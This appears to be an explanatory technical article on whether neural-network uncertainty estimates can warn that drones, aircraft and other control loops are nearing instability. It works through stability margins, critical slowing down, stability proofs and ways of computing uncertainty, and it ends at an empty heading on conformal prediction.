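# Neural network uncertainty as a warning of instability in control systems

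## Stability, learned controllers and the kinds of uncertainty

Neural network uncertainty is an estimate of how far a neural network's output may be from the truth. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training fits to data. Engineers use neural networks in the control systems of aircraft, drones and industrial plants, and some give an error band with each output. The band may widen during operation because the machine has met conditions missing from the training data, or because a part has broken. Engineers have therefore proposed treating a widening band as a warning that the machine is close to instability, the condition in which small disturbances grow instead of dying away.

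A warning of this sort would be useful because the usual ways of judging how close a machine is to instability need an accurate mathematical model of it. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early warning signals for loss of control* that damage can make such a model wrong just when it is needed.

### A drone holding its attitude

A quadrotor is a small drone with four propellers. Its attitude is its orientation in the air, described by three angles called roll, pitch and yaw. While it hovers, sensors measure its tilt many times a second, and the controller, a piece of software, compares the measured tilt with level and speeds up the propellers on the low side. Engineers call the drone the plant. The plant and controller form a closed loop because the sensors feed their measurements back to the controller. When a gust tips a healthy drone by a few degrees, the controller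 corrects, the drone overshoots slightly, the controller corrects again, and the swings die out.

Delay can make a controller's corrections destabilizing. A drone's motors need time to change speed, and by the time the extra thrust arrives, the drone may already be swinging back, so the thrust adds to the swing instead of cancelling it. Van Beers and colleagues show this effect in a simple simulated system. Their controller follows its target closely when it acts on the plant directly. When they add a slow actuator, with a time constant of two seconds, between the controller and the plant, the same controller with the same settings makes the output oscillate more and more widely.

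Too much gain does similar harm. Gain is the strength of the controller's response to each degree of error. The same paper has an example small enough to work through by hand: a mass on a spring with a damper, pushed by a slow actuator, where the controller's command is −K times the position. With the paper's constants (mass 1, damping 0.9, stiffness 0.8, actuator time constant 5), the motion x of the closed loop obeys

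5x‴ + 5.5x″ + 4.9x′ + (0.8 + K)x = 0.

For an equation of this form with positive coefficients, the oscillations die out only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here that means 5.5 × 4.9 > 5 × (0.8 + K), or K < 4.59, the limit the paper reports. The gain could triple from K = 1.5 before the system became unstable, but it could rise by only about half from K = 3.

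The stability margin is how much extra gain, delay or change in the plant the closed loop can take before it becomes unstable. *Stability Analysis*, a page from MathWorks, the company that makes the MATLAB engineering software, divides it into a gain margin and a phase margin. Phase is lag measured as a fraction of one oscillation, where a full cycle is 360 degrees. The tutorial page *stability margins* has an example with a phase margin of about 45 degrees, or an eighth of a cycle, at 0.8 radians per second. One cycle at that frequency lasts about 7.9 seconds, so the loop can take roughly one more second of delay. The margins also shrink together. In a worked example from MathWorks, doubling the gain cuts the gain margin from about 9 decibels (a factor of 2.8) to 2.7 decibels (a factor of 1.4) and the phase margin from about 45 degrees to 8.6. The loop is still stable, but its oscillations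 take much longer to fade.

Damage can use up the margin with little outward sign. Van Beers and colleagues flew a quadrotor with progressively more of the blade tips missing from one propeller. At 10% damage, its flight path closely followed that of the undamaged drone. At 15%, it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions. Near 30%, it consistently lost control in what drone pilots call a flyaway, an uncontrolled climb with violent oscillations in rotor speed. The damaged blade shook the accelerometer, and the controller over-corrected in response.

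A similar quadrotor running different control software could still hover at 55% damage. The paper attributes this mainly to the controller, which relied less on the accelerometer, although the second drone was also much lighter (283 grams versus 494) and had different motors. Either way, the margin depends on the whole closed loop and cannot be determined from the plant alone. Faults can also combine to make the loop unstable. In another of the paper's simulations, a small actuator lag and a sensor resonance did this together, though each was harmless alone.

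Loss of control means that the closed loop can no longer hold the desired behaviour, but tests need a more precise criterion, and each study sets its own. Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, used flights in which the drone spun about its vertical axis at up to 2,000 degrees per second. The spin, combined with the delay in the motors, made roll and pitch oscillate more and more until the drone crashed. They dated loss of control to the moment when roll or pitch first passed 90 degrees, because the attitude controller assumes smaller angles. The oscillations were already growing by then, so a warning can come before loss of control, as a study defines it, but after the loop has become unstable.

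### Where the network sits

A network can occupy three places in such a system, and its uncertainty means something different in each.

In a learned controller, a neural network produces all or part of the command, often as a correction to a conventional controller's output. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case, the Intelligent Flight Control System programme that NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15 fighter. Between 2006 and 2008 the aircraft flew with a network that kept learning during flight and added its output to that of a conventional control law. The network improved pitch control under structural damage. With control-surface faults the results were mixed, ranging from slightly better pitch response to occasional roll oscillations that the pilot's own corrections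 contributed to.

When a neural network learns in flight, a high learning rate removes errors quickly, but Emami and colleagues note that it acts as high gain, which can push actuators to their limits and excite vibrations that the design did not account for. A network meant to help control a damaged aircraft can therefore reduce its stability margin.

A learned model predicts the plant's response and issues no commands itself. The F-15 programme began with such models. Its networks, trained on the ground, estimated how strongly the aircraft would respond to its controls, but the flight controls never made full use of the estimates in the air. More recently, van Beers and de Visser (2024, *Peaking into the Black-box*) trained small networks to predict the aerodynamic forces and turning moments on a quadrotor. A controller may plan its commands from such predictions, in which case the model's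 errors reach the closed loop indirectly. If nothing in the loop uses the predictions, the model can be badly wrong without affecting stability. Its uncertainty might still be informative about stability, but only if the conditions that degrade its predictions also destabilise the loop.

A monitor turns sensor readings into a judgement, such as "propeller lost" or "loss of control in half a second". It is outside the control loop unless something acts on its output. One drone can carry both a learned controller and a monitor. In *Mid-flight Propeller Failure Detection and Control of Propeller-deficient Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a network trained by trial and reward commands the motors that still work, and a separate recurrent network, a type suited to sequences of readings, identifies the propeller failure. The controller's uncertainty is about what the motors should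 do, while the monitor's is about what has broken.

### Model uncertainty, noise uncertainty and the intervals

Suppose a learned model predicts how fast the drone will pitch after a given command. The prediction can be wrong because the network was trained on too little data from similar situations. This is model uncertainty, and more such data would reduce it. The prediction can also be wrong because turbulence and sensor noise make the result of the same command vary slightly each time. This is noise uncertainty, which more data of the same kind would not reduce. Researchers call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, respectively.

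The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) stresses that scatter which counts as noise in one model may be predictable in a richer one. For example, gusts are noise to a network that receives no wind measurements. If a wind sensor is added and the network is retrained with its data, the network can learn to predict part of the scatter.

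Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, lets an engineer add the two together. Haußmann and colleagues give the rule, known as the law of total variance. Imagine many networks that all fit the training data about equally well, each of which outputs a mean and a variance. Then

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means.

The first term is the noise part and the second is the model part. In practice, an ensemble of several networks trained for the same task replaces the many imagined networks. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) computes both terms this way for networks that predict the energies of atomic structures. It uses "epistemic" and "aleatoric" as working labels, without assuming that each term isolates a single cause. The same caution applies to a drone, since five networks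 can agree with each other and all be wrong.

Here, "output variance" means the variance among the networks' mean outputs, which reflects model uncertainty. A single network that outputs its own variance is usually estimating the uncertainty due to noise, so an alarm based on that variance would monitor a different quantity.

Engineers usually turn variances into intervals. A confidence interval is a range for the true average response. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the next observed value with a stated probability. Heskes (1996), in *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, shows the relation in one line:

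observed value − network output = (true average − network output) + noise.

The confidence interval accounts only for the bracketed term, while the prediction interval also accounts for the noise and therefore encloses the confidence interval.

In an invented example, a drone receives the same pitch command 100 times. Its pitch rate averages 40 degrees per second, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5 across trials. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 40 ± 1.96 × 5/√100, or about 39 to 41. The variance for the next trial is 25.25, of which 25 comes from noise and 0.25 from uncertainty about the average, so the 95% prediction interval is 40 ± 1.96 × √25.25, or about 30 to 50. With 10,000 trials, the confidence interval would narrow to 40 ± 0.1, but the prediction interval would hardly change.

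In a flight condition outside their training data, an ensemble of five networks might predict responses of 30, 36, 40, 44 and 50. The average is still 40. The variance among the outputs is 58 and the noise part is still 25, so the total is 83, which gives a prediction interval of about 22 to 58. The interval has nearly doubled in width, although the noise and the central prediction are the same as before. An alarm would rely on this widening, and it does occur in practice. Van Beers and de Visser found that their networks' prediction intervals widened considerably when the networks had to extrapolate beyond their training data, and stayed constant or shrank when they interpolated within it. Their experiment did not measure how close the drone was to instability.

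### Uncertainty as the warning, and uncertainty about a warning

Two uses of these quantities are easy to confuse. The first treats the uncertainty itself as the warning. An engineer monitors the width of the network's interval and sounds an alarm when it passes a threshold, on the theory that a wide interval means a small stability margin. NASA's 2004 claim that a wide error band showed nearness to the stability limit is an example.

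In the other, something else forecasts the instability, and the uncertainty describes how good that forecast is. This would help in the 2026 drone study, whose forecaster estimates the time left before loss of control from critical slowing down, the slower recovery from small disturbances that a system shows as it nears certain kinds of instability. On the smaller of the study's two main test drones, the forecasts averaged about 0.44 seconds and their errors had a standard deviation of about 0.5 seconds, so the typical error was as large as the forecast. With an interval around each forecast, an operator could tell whether a forecast of 0.4 seconds meant between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds or that loss of control could be immediate.

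A wide interval therefore signals danger if the uncertainty is itself the warning, but if the uncertainty qualifies a forecast, a wide interval means that the forecast is imprecise. In that case, the most serious result may be a narrow interval around a very short time. Evidence that a network's intervals have the right width supports the second use, but it doesn't show that the width tracks the stability margin, as the first use requires.

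The claim that needs testing is about timing and false alarms. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the loss of control, and how long it needs to be depends on what has to be done in that interval. Van Beers and colleagues judge 0.44 seconds sufficient for a drone whose control loop runs 4,000 times a second, but a human pilot would have barely begun to react in that time.

False alarms matter as much, because a monitor whose alarm was always on would miss nothing. The same study compared its forecaster with recurrent networks used as monitors in an earlier study. None of the networks' detections came late. But in 32 of the 49 flights that ended in loss of control, one network raised its alarm before the dangerous manoeuvre had begun. Another raised an alarm in four of the six ordinary flights.

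A fair test of an uncertainty alarm therefore needs both flights that end in loss of control and flights that do not, including hard manoeuvres in which the drone stays under control. The test should measure whether the uncertainty rises early enough before a loss of control for a pilot or backup controller to act, and how often it rises at other times.

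## When uncertainty and instability rise together, and when they do not

The stability margin depends on the whole closed loop, including its delays and any damage, while a network's uncertainty depends on the network, its training data and its inputs. The two can change independently, so an uncertainty alarm works only where some mechanism connects them.

### Networks with fixed weights

In *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks*, Böttcher (2025) writes a neural controller as a function of the plant's current state x and the trained weights w. If the weights stay fixed after training, the same x always produces the same command. The disagreement among five such networks therefore depends only on x, so a change in the plant can affect it only by changing the values of x.

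Suppose a drone's motors wear and respond more slowly. When the drone tilts by 5 degrees and turns at 10 degrees per second, the ensemble's outputs and their variance are exactly the same as they were in that state before the wear. The variance can change only once the slow motors carry the drone into tilts and turn rates that it seldom reached before.

The same argument covers Gaussian processes, a statistical method of learning functions that control theorists favour because it gives the uncertainty as an explicit formula. In the version that Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, the variance at a new input z is

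κ(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (G + N)⁻¹ k(z).

Here κ measures how similar two inputs are, k(z) lists the similarity of z to each training input, G lists the similarities among the training inputs, and N is the noise. The plant's observed outputs do not appear in the formula. With a single noise-free training point and the usual bell-shaped κ, the variance is 1 − exp(−d²/l²), where d is the distance from the training point and l is a length scale. It is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at distance l and 0.98 at distance 2l, however wrong the predictions there are. Engineers use observed outputs to choose l, but they typically hold it fixed afterward, as *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) does when it computes its error bounds.

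Designers can get around this limit in two ways. They can give the network a short history, such as the last half second of commands and responses. Slower motors then immediately produce unfamiliar combinations of commands and responses, even at familiar tilts. Designers can also let the network keep learning during operation, so that its uncertainty rises as its errors grow.

Learning during operation doesn't guarantee this, though. If κ and the noise level stay fixed, each new data point either narrows a Gaussian process's uncertainty or leaves it unchanged, even when the point contradicts all earlier data. For the uncertainty to rise, the model must re-estimate its noise from recent errors or discard old data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) can discard old data because it computes the uncertainty from a chosen window of past trials.

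### A loop with one number for its stability

A small example shows what the approach to instability does to a network's inputs. Let x be the deviation from a target, and let the closed loop obey

x(k+1) = λ x(k) + noise,

where k counts time steps and the noise has variance σ². The loop is stable if λ lies between −1 and 1. To make it concrete, let the plant multiply x by a at each step while the controller subtracts 0.5x, so that λ = a − 0.5. As the plant changes from a = 1 to 1.4 and then 1.49, λ goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 0.99, and the controller never changes. The figures that follow are illustrative arithmetic on this equation and do not come from any experiment.

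A disturbance shrinks by the factor λ at each step. It halves in one step at λ = 0.5, in about seven steps at 0.9 and in 69 steps at 0.99. As λ approaches 1, old disturbances last longer while new ones arrive, so x varies more widely. Once the variance V of x is steady, it satisfies V = λ²V + σ², so V = σ²/(1 − λ²). The lag-1 autocorrelation of x is λ.

| λ | Variance of x | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance of one-step forecast | Variance of ten-step forecast |
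|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 0.5 | σ² | 1.33σ² |
| 0.9 | 5.26σ² | 0.9 | σ² | 4.62σ² |
| 0.99 | 50.3σ² | 0.99 | σ² | 9.15σ² |

If the controller is replaced with an ensemble of linear controllers whose gains have mean 0.5 and variance s², their commands at any moment have variance s²x². As λ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the average of x² grows 38-fold, and so does the average variance of the commands. The ensemble's uncertainty therefore does rise as the loop approaches instability, while the loop is still stable.

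But squaring the sensor reading would give an engineer the same information as the ensemble here. The output variance also rises for reasons unrelated to stability. Gusts six times as strong would multiply it by 36, nearly as much, with λ still at 0.5. The lag-1 autocorrelation would stay at 0.5 in those gusts, so it is the better indicator in this example.

Trained networks seldom disagree in exact proportion to x². They tend to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree outside it, and van Beers and de Visser's intervals showed the same pattern. Suppose the training data cover deviations up to 5σ in either direction, and the noise is normally distributed. At λ = 0.5, about one reading in 67,000 falls outside that range. At λ = 0.9, about 3 in 100 do, and at λ = 0.99, nearly half do. Uncertainty would again rise with λ, this time because the plant would more often be where the networks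 had no data.

### Forecasts one step and ten steps ahead

By contrast, if a learned model has the right λ, its one-step prediction interval stays the same width as the system approaches instability. The only source of prediction error is the next noise term, whose variance is σ² whether λ is 0.5 or 0.99.

If λ changes and the model does not, the interval still keeps its width but is now too narrow. A model that assumes λ = 0.5 when the true value is 0.99 makes one-step errors with a variance of about 13σ², so its 95% interval contains the next value only about 41% of the time. An engineer could not detect this change from the width alone, but comparing the forecasts with the observed values would give strong evidence of it.

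Forecasts over many steps do widen, because each step's noise carries over into the next. The variance h steps ahead is σ²(1 − λ^(2h))/(1 − λ²), which gives the ten-step column in the table. This helps only if the model has tracked the change in λ. A model that still assumes λ = 0.5 would predict a ten-step variance of 1.33σ² when its actual errors had a variance of about 50σ².

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found a similar pattern with neural networks. They simulated systems with three state variables, varying the equivalent of λ. For each system they trained networks to predict one step ahead, then fed the predictions back in to forecast further. For clearly stable systems, the error soon settled to a steady level, which hardly differed between systems with λ below 0.25. As λ approached the limit, the error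 grew rapidly with the length of the forecast.

Their networks had trained on data from the system they were predicting, which is the favourable case where the model still matches the system. They also measured actual errors, which can be large even when a network's predicted interval is narrow. Raising the random disturbance alone from 10 to 15 times its usual level made the forecasts 15 times worse.

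### Critical slowing down and its limit for oscillations

The growing variance and autocorrelation in the table are the two usual measures of critical slowing down. Both depend on the system's dominant eigenvalue, μ, which sets how fast its slowest disturbance dies away. In continuous time, a disturbance fades as e^(μt), with μ negative while the system is stable, so the recovery time is −1/μ and grows as μ approaches zero. *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals* (Bury, Bauch and Anand, 2020) derives how this changes the statistics of steady and oscillating systems under small random disturbances. In the simplest case, the variance is σ²/(2|μ|), which doubles each time the distance to instability, |μ|, halves.

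The theory carries over to closed loops. Van Beers and colleagues tested it in 2025 on the mass, spring and slow actuator described earlier. As they raised the controller's gain from 0.5 to 3, the lag-1 autocorrelation rose and the disk margin shrank. The disk margin is a stability margin that allows gain and phase to vary at the same time. They found a similar result in drone flights with damaged blades.

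Many control systems, including the mass on its spring, lose stability by oscillating. By the formula in the previous section, the mass would oscillate about once every 6.3 seconds at its limit. If an oscillation shrinks by a factor r and advances by an angle θ with each sample, its lag-1 autocorrelation is r cos θ, according to Bury and colleagues' formula. As the system nears instability, r approaches 1 and the autocorrelation approaches cos θ, which may be far below 1.

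For an oscillation of 10 cycles a second, sampling 500 times a second gives a θ of 7.2 degrees and an autocorrelation limit of 0.99, while sampling 50 times a second gives 72 degrees and 0.31. An alarm set at 0.9 would never sound at 50 samples a second, although the drone is in the same danger. At 20 samples a second, each sample falls half a cycle after the last, so the limit is −1 and the autocorrelation falls as instability nears.

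According to Bury and colleagues, when the oscillation frequency is fixed, autocorrelation rises as the system approaches instability if the lag is shorter than a quarter of the period, and falls if the lag is close to half the period. They use this to explain why earlier studies of oscillatory instabilities reported both trends, and they recommend computing autocorrelation at several lags.

They also propose watching the highest peak in the signal's power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. Halving the distance to instability doubles the variance but quadruples the peak. In simulations of a harvested animal population, they scored each measure by how well it separated runs approaching a transition from runs that were not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before a sudden collapse without oscillation, the peak scored 0.83 and the variance 0.53. Before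 the onset of oscillation, the peak did only slightly better than the variance, scoring 0.98 compared with 0.96.

Critical slowing down requires a gradual approach to instability, so van Beers and colleagues exclude collisions and sudden catastrophic faults from their 2026 forecaster. Its measures are also relative. A rise from the healthy baseline shows that the stability margin has shrunk, but not how much remains. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) still describes such signals as limited in their ability to warn reliably and to predict when a tipping point will occur.

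### Four combinations

Since uncertainty and closeness to instability can each be high or low, a monitored system can be in any of four conditions.

| | Near instability | Far from instability |
|---|---|---|
| **Network uncertain** | A drone enters a fast spin that is absent from its training data, and motor delay makes roll and pitch oscillate. | A drone trained only on slow flights cruises steadily at a higher speed, with plenty of margin. |
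| **Network certain** | Worn motors add delay while the drone is still making small, familiar movements. | A healthy drone hovers in the conditions it trained in. |

An uncertainty alarm is right in two of the table's cases, when uncertainty is high and the system is unstable, and when uncertainty is low and the system is stable. A drone cruising at a speed it wasn't trained on would set off a false alarm, which might lead only to an unnecessary landing. Continued training at that speed would eventually stop the false alarms. The worn motors are a more serious problem because the drone becomes unstable without setting off the alarm, and more training data from the healthy drone would not help.

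A variant of the earlier equation shows that a small change can bring a loop close to instability without producing many unfamiliar readings. Suppose the plant obeys x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + noise and the controller commands u = −0.9x. The gain could rise from 0.9 to 2 before the loop became unstable. Delaying the command by one sample lowers that limit to 1, so a gain increase of 11% would destabilise the loop. With the gain still at 0.9, the delay raises the standard deviation of x only from 1.0σ to 2.7σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the training data include ordinary manoeuvres out to 10σ, only about one reading in 5,000 falls outside that range, and an ensemble that agrees throughout the range would still agree on nearly every reading.

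In this example, the delay raises lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.1 to 0.53, so a comparison with the healthy baseline would reveal the change. But if the gain then rises slowly towards its limit, the autocorrelation falls slightly, to 0.50, because a higher gain also speeds up the oscillation and so increases θ. An alarm that triggers only when the autocorrelation approaches 1 would therefore give no warning before the crash.

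### Precursors and late signs

A rise in uncertainty is a precursor of instability only if it appears while the loop can still recover from disturbances. It can also be a late sign, appearing after the loop has become unstable because the growing oscillation has carried the plant into states that the network never trained on. In a recording of a crash, both look like a rise in uncertainty before the loss of control.

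The same network may or may not give a precursor, depending on the weather. In the first example, training data out to 5σ gave one, since 3% of readings already lay outside that range at λ = 0.9. In air ten times calmer, σ would be a tenth as large, so the same range would extend to 50σ. That is about seven standard deviations of x even at λ = 0.99, so practically no reading would be unfamiliar until the loop had become unstable. A drone in still air could therefore get less warning than one in a breeze.

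A late sign can still be useful if the oscillation grows slowly. Suppose the training data cover tilts up to 30 degrees, and loss of control means passing 90 degrees, as in the 2026 drone study. The oscillation then has to triple between the alarm and the loss of control. If it grows by 10% per cycle, that takes 11.5 cycles, or 2.3 seconds at five cycles a second. If it doubles every cycle, that takes only 0.3 seconds. The lead time is therefore shortest for the most violent instabilities.

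Experiments on combustion suggest that warnings based on the size of the swings may come late even before the limit. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports that the variance of the fluctuations stayed close to zero until almost the onset of thermoacoustic instability, in which sound and heat release reinforce each other, and then rose sharply. The lag-1 autocorrelation, by contrast, rose gradually. An ensemble whose disagreement grows with x² would follow the variance and also give a late warning. However, *System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics* (2021) cites earlier work in which both variance and autocorrelation rose well before an oscillatory instability.

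An engineer can tell a precursor from a late sign by testing the control loop at several fixed distances from its stability limit, without crossing it. A precursor rises as the loop gets closer to the limit, while a late sign stays flat at every distance tested, even if it changes sharply in recordings of crashes.

### Stability guarantees that include model uncertainty

Control theorists do have proofs that connect a model's errors to stability. Most use a Lyapunov function, a measure V of how far the system is from its target, somewhat like stored energy. If V falls at every step, the system returns to the target. Schoellig and colleagues explain how model error enters: engineers treat it as a disturbance w and show that

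change in V per step ≤ −α(size of x) + γ(size of w),

where α and γ are functions that grow from zero. The system then settles into a region around the target, and the size of the region depends on the largest error. In the λ example, an error of at most w̄ per step keeps x within w̄/(1 − λ) in the long run, which is 2w̄ at λ = 0.5 and 100w̄ at 0.99. The error and the margin enter this bound separately. Doubling w̄ doubles the region but leaves λ where it was.

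Uncertainty and instability are more closely linked when the model's error concerns the dynamics themselves. If the model is wrong about how strongly the plant amplifies x, the true λ differs from the calculated one, and the loop is unstable if the difference exceeds the margin. *UQ-ACE* (2026), a method for tuning controllers, estimates the probability that the loop is stable. It draws many plant models consistent with the data, combines each with the proposed controller, and calculates the share of closed loops that are stable by at least a chosen amount.

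In the one-number loop, suppose the models give λ an average of 0.8, and a model counts as stable only if its λ is below 0.95. If the standard deviation among the models is 0.05, 99.9% of them are stable, but if it is 0.2, only 77% are. If the average is 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.2 is harmless, because the margin between the average and 0.95 is wider and 99.9% are again stable. The clearest condition for treating uncertainty as a warning is that it must concern the dynamics of the loop and be large compared with this margin. An alarm based only on the width of the interval does not take the margin into account.

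*Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) proves a result of the same form for a learned closed loop. It compares the loop with a substitute system that is stable by construction. If the discrepancy between them stays below the substitute's margin of decrease everywhere outside a small region around the target, and the loop is already stable inside that region, then the loop returns to the target from any starting point. Engineers must check the discrepancy condition after training, and a loop that fails it may still be stable.

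An uncertainty estimate can replace the true error in such a proof only if it does not understate that error. *A Robust Controller based on Gaussian Processes for Robotic Manipulators* (2025) relies on a bound which ensures that, with a chosen probability, the error is at most √β times the Gaussian process's standard deviation at every point of a limited region. The bound assumes bounded noise and a true error function that is smooth in a sense the kernel defines. It also makes β very large, since one of β's two terms is 300γ ln³((n+1)/δ), where n is the number of data points, δ is the permitted chance of failure and γ measures how informative the data can be. With n = 100, δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, that term alone widens the band to more than 360 standard deviations on each side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. An alarm threshold taken directly from such a bound would be of little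 practical use.

Conformal prediction avoids the smoothness assumption by using errors on held-out data. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses it to bound model error and derive stability for a closed loop designed entirely from data. The guarantee requires new data to resemble the old. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a controller designed around such a bound loses the guarantee because it drives the plant along different paths from those that produced the bound. The paper therefore updates the controller in stages and limits how much the model error can increase at each stage.

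That remedy deals with shifts that the controller causes, but damage causes a different kind. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) states the usual assumption that the controller may change which states the system visits, but not the errors to expect in any given state. Worn motors violate this assumption because the drone now responds differently at the same tilt and turning rate.

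Schoellig and colleagues consider reliable uncertainty estimates for neural networks an unsolved problem, and show that even simpler methods become overconfident when their built-in assumptions are wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that no controller can be robust to unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary size.

When an uncertainty bound grows past the margin in one of these stability proofs, the proof no longer applies to the control loop. The loop may still be stable, but this is a sound reason for caution, and a run-time monitor could act on it. Worn motors can also invalidate the proof without widening the bound.

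## Computing the uncertainty estimate and checking it

A trained network usually returns one number for each input, without indicating how far off it may be. Engineers can add a spread to that number in several ways. Some methods take ten times as much computation as others, but for an alarm it matters more what makes the spread widen. Depending on the method, that may be unfamiliar inputs, large outputs or recent mistakes.

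### Distributions over the weights

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights. A Bayesian method instead gives every possible set a probability proportional to how plausible it was before training times how well it explains the data. To estimate the uncertainty of a prediction, an engineer draws perhaps 100 sets from this distribution, runs the network with each, and adds the variance among the outputs to the noise variance. NASA's confidence tool for flight controllers that learn during flight uses Bayesian estimates.

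Accurate sampling takes a great deal of computation, and Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, note that the cost can be prohibitive. A common shortcut treats the distribution near the trained weights as a bell curve, and the output as a straight-line function of the weights over that small range. The model variance at an input is then

gᵀ Σ g,

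where g lists how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly, and Σ holds the variances of the weights and the covariances between them. The variance is large where the output depends on weights that the data did not pin down. Σ has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with 10,000 weights needs 100 million entries. Engineers reduce this by treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain, or by storing a compressed Σ. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a compressed version on a network that scores a robot's planned actions, to flag states and actions unlike those in the training data.

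The simplest case shows both what widens such an estimate and how it can fail to widen. Take a model with one weight, y = wx plus noise of variance σ², trained on n readings at x = 1 or x = −1. The variance of the next observation at x is

σ²(1 + x²/n).

With 100 training readings, moving from x = 1 to x = 10 roughly doubles the variance. With 30,000 readings, which is one minute of flight data at 500 samples a second, the same move raises it by a third of one percent. The formula assumes that the response is a straight line everywhere, so with plenty of data at x = 1 it gives very little uncertainty at x = 10, even if the true response bends. A network can bend in many ways outside its data, so its uncertainty estimate can grow more there.

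Some Bayesian methods keep updating the distribution during operation. The method in *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (2026) updates it after every observed step of a simulated cart that balances a pole. The network predicted the cart's motion better than a Gaussian process, the usual non-neural comparison, but the paper notes that the Gaussian process used only the latest 500 samples.

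Computation time is the usual reason for such limits. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so going from 500 points to 10,000 multiplies it by 8,000. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* proves its results for Gaussian processes but uses ensembles of neural networks in practice, partly for this reason. When a Gaussian process is practical to fit, its variance grows with distance from the training inputs, according to the formula in the previous section.

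### Ensembles and the bootstrap

Heskes built his ensemble by a method called bootstrapping. From a training set of P examples he drew P at random, returning each example to the pool before the next draw. Some examples appear several times in such a sample, and about 37% don't appear at all. He trained a network on the sample and stopped when its error on the missing 37% began to rise, then repeated the procedure with a fresh sample for each further network. The average output is the prediction, and with B networks the model variance is

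(1/(B − 1)) × sum of (each network's output − average output)².

A prediction interval also needs the noise variance. Van Beers and de Visser estimate it with one more network, trained on data that the ensemble did not use. For each reading, they square the ensemble's error, subtract the model variance and replace any negative result with zero. Calling the result r², they train the extra network to output a variance s² that minimises

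½ × sum of [ln s² + r²/s²].

At any given input, this quantity is lowest when s² equals the average r². Suppose the model variance is 9 and two readings at the same input have errors of 7 and 2. Subtracting 9 from the squared errors gives 40 and −5. The −5 is replaced by zero, so the r² values are 40 and 0, and the estimated noise variance is their average, 20. Without the replacement, it would be 17.5. The replacement raises the estimate, and according to the paper, the bootstrap tends to give wide intervals.

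An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation of one. That may be a serious problem for large networks, but a network with 12 inputs and 20 hidden units needs only 260 multiplications per prediction, so ten of them need only 2,600. Many engineers now skip the resampling and train every network on all the data from different random starting weights.

The networks tend to disagree outside their training data because training doesn't force them to agree there, but their disagreement can be smaller than their error.

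### Dropout at run time

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's hidden units at each step. If the engineer leaves dropout on during operation and runs the network 50 times on the same input, the 50 outputs differ, and their variance serves as the model variance. Pearce and colleagues mention the theoretical justification, which interprets dropout as an approximation to the Bayesian distribution over weights. This method needs only one trained network but has to run it many times for each prediction.

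What makes this spread widen is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer. Its output is a sum of contributions c, one from each hidden unit. If each unit has a probability p of switching off, and the network scales up the remaining units to keep the average the same, the variance is

(p/(1 − p)) × sum of c².

Ten units that contribute 4 each give an output of 40. With p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 4.2. If a larger tilt doubles every contribution, the output becomes 80 and the standard deviation 8.4, whether or not the training data contained many tilts of that size. More training data would reduce the standard deviation only if it changed the contributions. An alarm based on the standard deviation may therefore sound during hard manoeuvres that are well covered in the training data.

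### Networks that output an interval

Pearce and colleagues train a network to output the lower and upper bounds directly. They start from the idea that a good interval is as narrow as possible while containing the promised share of the data, and turn it into a quantity for training to minimise, called a loss:

average width of the intervals that contain their data point + c × (n/(α(1 − α))) × max(0, (1 − α) − coverage)².

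Here n is the number of data points in a training batch, α is the permitted share of data points outside their intervals, and c is a weight the engineer chooses. For a batch of 100 and a 95% target, coverage of 90% adds a penalty of about 5.3c. At 95% or above, the penalty is zero and the loss depends only on the average interval width. That average excludes intervals that miss their data point, so shrinking them further does not reduce the loss. Pearce and colleagues call the method quality-driven.

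Training follows the slope of the loss, but coverage has no useful slope because it jumps whenever an interval's bound crosses a data point. With a plain count of the points inside, the only slope would come from the interval width, so training would keep shrinking the intervals. The method therefore replaces the count with a steep S-shaped curve, so that a point close to a bound counts as partly inside.

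A single network trained this way accounts for noise but not for model uncertainty, because the loss is computed only on the training data. The full method trains an ensemble and adds the disagreement among the networks' bounds to the intervals. Like the bootstrap's, its intervals widen in unfamiliar conditions because the networks disagree more there, and it takes a similar amount of computation to run. On ten benchmark datasets, its intervals were on average over 10% narrower than those of the best earlier method.

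### Conformal prediction

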